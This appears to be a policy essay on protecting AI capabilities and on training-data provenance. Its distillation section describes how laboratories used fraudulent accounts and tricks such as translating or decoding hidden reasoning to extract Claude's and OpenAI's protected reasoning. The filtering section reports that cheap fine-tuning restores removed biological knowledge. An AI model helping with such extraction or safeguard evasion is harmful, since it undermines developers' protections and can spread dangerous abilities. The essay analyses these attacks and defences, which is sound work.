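As AI progress makes old weights less valuable, the methods behind that progress become more valuable. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's five security levels to algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems. A thief can use stolen weights immediately, but needs chips, data and engineers to use a stolen training method. The thief can, however, apply that method to every later model or sell it to a better-equipped buyer. Stolen weights can also reveal some of the methods that produced them.

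Size does not protect methods from theft. A 3,000-character description would cross even the 1-megabit link in 24 milliseconds, and a person could explain some ideas over the phone. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong relation between an insight's value and how easy it is to defend. The central mechanism of the transformer, for example, is simple enough that someone could have leaked it in casual conversation.

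The 20 experts consulted worried most about people, including employees who talk too freely at conferences or parties. A developer can confine weights to servers, but its methods also exist in code, documents and researchers' heads. The main defence is to limit how much each person knows, but research often requires people to combine ideas from several areas.

At level 5, staff would work only in isolated facilities, accept travel restrictions and perhaps live on site. Experts from intelligence backgrounds mostly considered measures such as shielded rooms essential against states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that they were worth the cost. Only one of the 20 experts specialized in AI research, so the study is weak evidence of how much such restrictions would slow a laboratory.

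SB 53's security clause and the abandoned export control both concern model weights, so a company could comply with either and still have the methods for its next three models stolen.

### Distillation: copying ability through the front door

Distillation also gets around weight security, because the copier needs only the model's answers. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*). Anthropic also said that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

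Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, describes much larger campaigns and attributes them to seven laboratories. It gives totals for five:

| Laboratory | Period in 2026 | Exchanges observed |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | More than 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | More than 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | More than 12.1 million |
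| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | More than 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | More than 400,000 |

If Alibaba's exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens, Anthropic's servers sent out about 1.2 terabytes of text as answers to requests, slightly more than the size of the trillion-parameter file.

The laboratories particularly wanted Claude's written reasoning, which Anthropic hides or summarises. Some asked Claude to translate its earlier reasoning into another language. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved the coded reference that replaces the hidden reasoning, then opened a new session and had Claude turn the reference back into text. Anthropic also found that both companies had secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude. Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges for training.

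OpenAI had a similar experience. Its *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* reports that, from early July, operators extracted protected reasoning without breaking its encryption or entering a database. OpenAI linked part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot but offered no hard evidence for the link, as Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*.

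The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) take a similar view to the companies. In a joint advisory, they describe distillation as the core of these laboratories' strategy and conclude that it makes their development faster and cheaper. The companies have a commercial interest in this account, and neither they nor the agencies have published enough for an outsider to calculate how much of the models' ability came from distillation.

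Distillation has limits. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes that the result depends partly on how many outputs the copier obtains and how much compute it has for training. The NSA, CISA and FBI advisory states that Moonshot trained K3 on a significant amount of data from Fable 5, yet K3 scored far below Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench 4. This gives only a rough idea of what distillation can miss, since Fable 5.1 is a later version and Moonshot also trained K3 in other ways.

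Hiding a model's reasoning gives some protection against distillation, in which a student model is trained on another model's outputs. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许 2026) reports an Anthropic experiment with students trained on the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8. A student trained on the full reasoning scored 80.4 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, while one trained only on summaries scored 71.8 per cent. The report gives no score for the student before this training, so it is unclear how much it learned from the summaries.

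Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates from early evidence that new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by around 90 to 99 per cent. A 90 per cent cut to Alibaba's exchanges would leave about 15 million, nearly as many as the total from the three campaigns that alarmed Anthropic in February. A 99 per cent cut would leave 1.5 million. The difference matters a great deal because Anthropic has found that a distiller can make significant gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected.

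OpenAI reports similar progress. According to *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026), the success rate of one kind of extraction attack fell from 54.0 per cent on GPT-6 Astra to 0.2 per cent on GPT-6.2 Astra. O’Shei objects that hiding the reasoning hurts customers, who use it to notice when an agent is going wrong.

Distillers also move to easier targets. Anthropic says Zhipu gave up trying to copy Fable's hacking skills and switched to an older Claude model and another company's leading model because their safeguards were weaker. One developer's defences may therefore protect its own model without stopping those skills from spreading. Restricting access seems to work better. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which are not open to the public. But a company that sells its best model to everyone can't use this defence.

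If distillation is part of why open-weight models are only months behind, better defences against it would delay the public's access to an equally capable model, so weight security would be useful for longer.

### Systems that keep learning

A system that learns while people use it would have no final file, but a thief could still copy the weights it had at any given moment. The copy would fall behind as the original kept learning. The developer would have to guard a long series of snapshots, each valuable for a short time. If each customer's version learned separately, the developer would have many more files to guard, and some would contain what the model had learned from a customer's private work.

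Someone who steals only the weights also lacks the tools, stored notes and scaffolds around them, but may be able to build substitutes. As these parts contribute more of the system's ability, security rules would have to cover them too.

### How long each kind of protection is needed

The periods below are rough judgments, and the first could change quickly if open-weight models caught up or fell further behind.

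| What the developer protects | What ends the need | Likely length |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of a general frontier model | The public can download an equal model | Months |
| Weights with a rare, dangerous ability | Many others can train it, or society has defences | One to several years |
| A training method | Others discover it, or a better one replaces it | Weeks to years |
| Hidden reasoning | Rivals no longer learn much from it | While the model is on sale and ahead |
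| One snapshot of a system that keeps learning | Later snapshots are much better | Perhaps weeks, then the next one needs it |

Many of the security measures are the same in every row. Strong login checks, encrypted disks, limited access, prompt removal of departing employees' accounts and monitoring for intruders would protect a drug formula or a bank's records just as well. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues regard their first two levels as ordinary good practice and compare the third to what security-conscious defence contractors already do. A law requiring these measures would remain useful even if models no longer came as single large files, while one that relied on traffic caps would depend on the file staying large.

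The highest security levels take years to build, longer than most models stay ahead of open-weight ones. A developer therefore has to start building a level 5 facility before it has a dangerous model. The investment can still make sense, because the same building and vetted staff can protect each new model and the methods used to train it.

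## Data provenance rules and the facts they rest on

Data provenance rules concern the data used to train AI models, and they serve several purposes. Authors want to know whether a developer used their work. People have legal rights over their personal data. A business that builds on a model may need to know whether some languages or groups were missing from its training data. Biosecurity researchers want to keep dangerous knowledge out of models.

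| Purpose | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Copyright | The developer used protected works |
| Privacy | The developer used personal data |
| Finding bias | The make-up of the data affects how the model treats people |
| Safety | Data predicts ability; dangerous abilities depend on data that people can identify; the data comes from outside the developer |

Copyright and privacy duties assume very little about how AI works. A novelist's claim, for example, doesn't depend on whether the novel made the model more capable. If developers stopped using other people's books, the copyright duty would apply less often, but it would not have failed. A safety rule that relies on data records can fail when developers stop using the data it covers, because a model could gain the same dangerous ability from another source while its records looked harmless.

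### The EU's summary of training content

The AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model, including open-weight ones, to publish a summary of the content used for training. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form. It covers every stage from pretraining to fine-tuning and asks for:

- the amount of text, in one of three bands (under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more);
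- the name of each large public dataset, meaning one that makes up more than 3 per cent of the public data of its type;
- the top 10 per cent of the internet domains the provider scraped, ranked by amount of content;
- whether the provider trained on its users' data, and from which services;
- the models whose outputs it used as training data.

Small companies have to list only the top 5 per cent of domains or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. No company has to name individual works or give the proportions of its data mix, and companies have to say very little about licensed data.

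A large provider that scraped 2 million domains would list 200,000 of them, and an author whose website was among the other 1.8 million would learn nothing from the list. The Commission recommends that providers answer questions about unlisted domains, but they don't have to. The AI Office checks whether a provider has filled in the template properly, not whether it used a particular book. The summary can therefore give an author grounds to investigate, but rarely proof that the provider used their work.

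Providers must publish the summary when they put a model on the EU market. They have until August 2027 for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025.

Early compliance was poor. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for summaries in January 2026 and found four, none of them from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They scored the four on up to 242 points, along with a similar document Microsoft had published for Phi-4 without calling it an EU summary.

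| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 93% | 97% |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash | 88% | 71% |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87% | 95% |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 83% | 86% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33% | 25% |

In the template's section on the use of public data, Microsoft wrote that it follows all relevant laws on personal information. The scores mostly measure how well a provider filled in the form. Bria AI had little to disclose because it trained only on licensed data, but it still scored well.

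The search took place more than six months before the Commission could fine anyone, so it is weak evidence about compliance now. The AI Office has since opened a complaint tool and a whistleblower tool, as Mätzler reports, which should make a missing summary easier to notice.

### California's AB 2013

California's Assembly Bill 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. It aims to let consumers compare AI systems and decide how far to trust them, according to Jones Day's *California Bill Will Require Disclosures About Data Used in Training AI Models* (2025). The law firm Goodwin (2025) explains that the law applies to anyone who builds or substantially modifies a generative AI system for public use by Californians. Developers must post a "high-level summary" of their training data that covers 12 categories of information, including whether the data contains copyrighted or personal material and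 whether the developer used synthetic data.

AB 2013 leaves "high-level" undefined. Crowell & Moring's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025) notes that the law also lacks a compliance mechanism and provisions to protect trade secrets.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all published their documents on time, according to the law firm Davis+Gilbert. Goodwin (2026) found that OpenAI's is a short summary that touches on each category, while Anthropic's is more structured. Neither comes close to describing particular datasets, according to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026). Later that month, Blankvoort and colleagues could not find an EU summary from any of the three companies. One likely reason for the difference is that California's law required less disclosure.

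xAI sued the state instead, arguing among other things that the law would expose trade secrets. A federal judge refused to block enforcement, according to AI CERTs' *California’s Data Transparency Law*, a training company's guide. Kris Yotam's wiki's *California Assembly Bill 2013 (2024)* points out that OpenAI's and Anthropic's compliance weakens xAI's argument, since it suggests that a company can obey the law without giving away anything sensitive. But it also suggests that the law achieves little. A disclosure too vague to help a competitor is probably too vague to help an author or a consumer.

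### Restricting hazardous biological data

Disclosure does not keep dangerous data out of a model. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes controlling access to some of that data at its source. It sorts pathogen data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, modeled on laboratory safety levels. More than 100 researchers endorsed the general idea of data controls after a meeting for the 50th anniversary of the Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on limits to genetic engineering. A related article in *Science*, *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), also draws on that endorsement.

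Some developers of biological models already leave out viral data voluntarily. But Jassi Pannu, who co-wrote the proposal, says in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) that these developers have to guess which data is dangerous because they have no expert guidance. Pannu wants legitimate researchers to have access, but objects to anonymous, untraceable downloads.

The proposal would work better for new data than for data that is already public. Large collections of viral sequences are public, and anyone who has copied them can train a model on them. But *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), a post about a US National Academies report, notes that good datasets are rare outside a few areas such as protein sequences and structures. Governments could still control much of the data that laboratories have yet to produce.

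Controls could also slow the response to an emergency. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post otherwise favourable to the proposal, discusses how it would have worked early in the pandemic. In January 2020 scientists posted the new virus's genome online, and vaccine developers began work within days. A tiered system would need a way to release such data almost immediately.

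### What filtering removes, and how cheaply others can restore it

Restricting data makes models safer only if a model trained without the data also lacks the dangerous ability. Researchers can test this by training two otherwise similar models, one on all the data and one on a filtered version.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) filtered the training data for language models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on 550 billion tokens. The strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list related to biological threats, about 8 to 9 per cent of the total. A less strict version passed some of the flagged documents to a small classifier, which kept the harmless ones.

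On the standard multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons, always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer correctly from the options alone, and added a version in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models did about as well as random guessing on that version, and their general knowledge did not noticeably suffer.

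The team then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training. But 300 million tokens is only about 1/1,800 of the original training data. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that the computation would cost less than $100.

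Suitable text may cost far more than that. O'Brien and colleagues cite a cost of over $200,000 for the test questions and datasets they used, and think genuinely dangerous material would be harder to assemble. If so, filtering and access controls depend on each other, because filtering protects a model only while attackers lack the removed data.

Later experiments suggest that filtering has a larger effect on larger models. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They tested filtering individual tokens as well as whole documents, since a dangerous sentence can appear in an otherwise ordinary page. With token filtering, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute, compared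 with about 1/30 for document filtering. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, also found that the effect grew with model size, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

Maiwald and colleagues trained models on protein sequences instead of ordinary text, with and without viral proteins in the training data. The models ranged from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. With increasing size, the models trained without viral proteins improved only 36 per cent as much as the others at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99 per cent as much on other proteins.

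Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the average performance of even the largest model for $47 to $79 of computing time. It used less than half a per cent of that model's training compute, as estimated by the 6ND formula. The researchers left out the cost of finding the data because most of the data is public.

The loss also varied widely between viruses. Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for most of it. Filtering made almost no difference on nine mutation tests for the influenza family. The researchers trained each model only once and measured predictions about proteins, not the ability to cause harm.

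One result does support access controls. When the researchers removed data on only some viral families, the models mostly lost ability on those families and kept it on others, so data on related families did not make up for what was missing. Maiwald and Oliver Crook, who co-wrote the paper, also helped write the Biosecurity Data Levels proposal, but other teams could repeat the experiment with public data.

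It is unclear whether data filtering would be harder to undo in a frontier model than in a smaller one. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed a smaller share of their original training compute to recover, while Maiwald and colleagues found that larger protein models needed a larger share. Both studies used models far smaller than frontier models.

### Which abilities depend on identifiable data

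Biology is probably the easiest case for filtering. Databases label proteins by the virus they come from, and the relevant facts are precise and appear in few documents. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for this kind of knowledge but not for tendencies, such as being rude or complying with harmful requests. A model can learn a tendency from almost anywhere, and some earlier studies found that models trained without toxic text became easier to provoke. Research from October 2026 found that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

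Hacking seems to fall between the two. Roland and colleagues included cybersecurity in their experiments, and a filter can remove manuals and published attack code. But finding a new flaw also takes general skill at reading programs, and removing the text that teaches this skill would ruin the model's ability to program.

Even where a filter works, a user can supply the missing facts. O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models 1,000 questions, each with a passage containing the answer, and the models did well. The researchers note that someone who can find the passage may not need the model much. That is less reassuring when the model is an agent that can search thousands of papers and combine what it finds.

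Roland and colleagues propose a method that would also make training data a less reliable guide to what a model can do. It trains parts of the network, called modules, to hold particular kinds of dangerous knowledge, so that a developer can remove them before release. The result resembles a model trained on filtered data, and one training run can produce several versions for different users. A summary of the training data would list the dangerous material for every version, including those with the relevant modules removed. Regulators would need to test each version or check which modules it contains.

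### Data that developers make themselves

The third safety assumption, that data comes from outside the developer, is already partly false. Developers train models on synthetic data written by other models and on a model's own attempts at tasks. The two practices affect provenance records differently.

Synthetic data lengthens the chain between a model and the original works behind it. Suppose model A trains on a novel and writes a million short texts, and model B trains on those texts. In the EU, B's training-data summary must name A and link to A's summary if A is on the market. The novelist can follow the link, but A's summary lists only the most heavily scraped domains. If A is an older model, its summary may not exist until August 2027. If A is an internal model, B's provider has to describe A's training data only in general terms, and only if it knows what the data were and somebody's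 legal rights depend on the description. DeepSeek merged its own expert models, which suggests how much of the chain can lie inside one company.

The template covers distillation directly, and the European Commission says one aim is to let companies see when others have used their models. That works when providers are honest, but a company that gets its data through fraudulent accounts has an obvious reason to leave the source out. If US agencies are right about how Moonshot trained Kimi K3, a truthful EU summary for that model would have to name Anthropic's Fable 5.

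A longer chain between the original text and the trained model makes the use of a copyrighted work harder to prove, and raises the question of whether its author has any claim over a model trained on paraphrases. Privacy duties are less affected, because a person's address is still personal data after a model has rewritten the sentence around it. A developer can run the same safety filter on synthetic text as on scraped text. If the developer filters only the scraped text, a teacher model's output can reintroduce the virology that the filter removed.

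Reinforcement learning in simulated tasks can give a model skills that don't trace back to any outside data source. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. It used no record of human games, so a list of its data sources would have been almost empty. Similarly, a language model might practise breaking into simulated computer networks while a program checks whether each attempt succeeded. It would gain the skill by practising on an exercise the developer wrote.

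The EU template has fields for feedback from other AI models and for data that people produce during reinforcement learning. Neither field fits well when a model practises tasks that a program grades. A provider could describe this training under "other sources of data", which requires only a narrative description. A better record for safety would list the tasks the model practised and how the developer rewarded success. Officials could learn more about a model's hacking ability from that list than from 200,000 domain names.

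This problem is less advanced in biology, because many questions about living things still need a laboratory experiment, whereas a computer can immediately check whether a program runs. Controls on outside data should therefore remain useful for longer in biology than in software.

A model that keeps learning from its users would add another gap. The template excludes material that a model only processes while answering, unless the model learns from it. If the model does learn from it, every conversation could become training data, but the provider normally has to update the summary only every six months.

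### Learning from fewer documents

If sample efficiency improves, so that models learn more from the same amount of data, provenance rules become easier to follow. A future model might, like a child, need only about 100 million words. That would fill about 1,000 long books, and the provider could name every one. Ten people reading full-time at 250 words a minute could check them all in about four months. The same team would need some 80,000 years to read the 33 trillion tokens DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on. With the smaller collection, authors could find out for certain whether their work was used, and reviewers could remove hazardous passages that an automatic filter would miss.

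The same improvement makes each remaining mistake more serious. In a hypothetical example, a dataset contains 5,000 dangerous documents and a filter catches 99 per cent of them, leaving 50. That is good enough if a model needs 1,000 such documents to learn the skill, but if a better model needs only 20, the filter would have to catch more than 99.6 per cent.

There are early signs of this effect. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 learned some French from scattered phrases in English documents, although its developers had tried to train it only on English. They warn that very capable models might learn a dangerous skill from a few samples that the filter misses, or from a few examples in a prompt. In their experiments, even a small increase in labelling errors made filtering much less effective.

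Access controls have the same weakness. They work better when a model needs a large dataset to learn a skill, because a leak of a few files then does little harm and a download big enough to matter may attract attention. If a few files are enough, the controls have to stop every leak, and the high price of assembling fine-tuning data would no longer deter attackers much.

Better sample efficiency therefore gives developers who want to comply a dataset small enough to document and clean. But it also lets anyone else who can train or fine-tune a model add the knowledge that was left out, using only a handful of documents.
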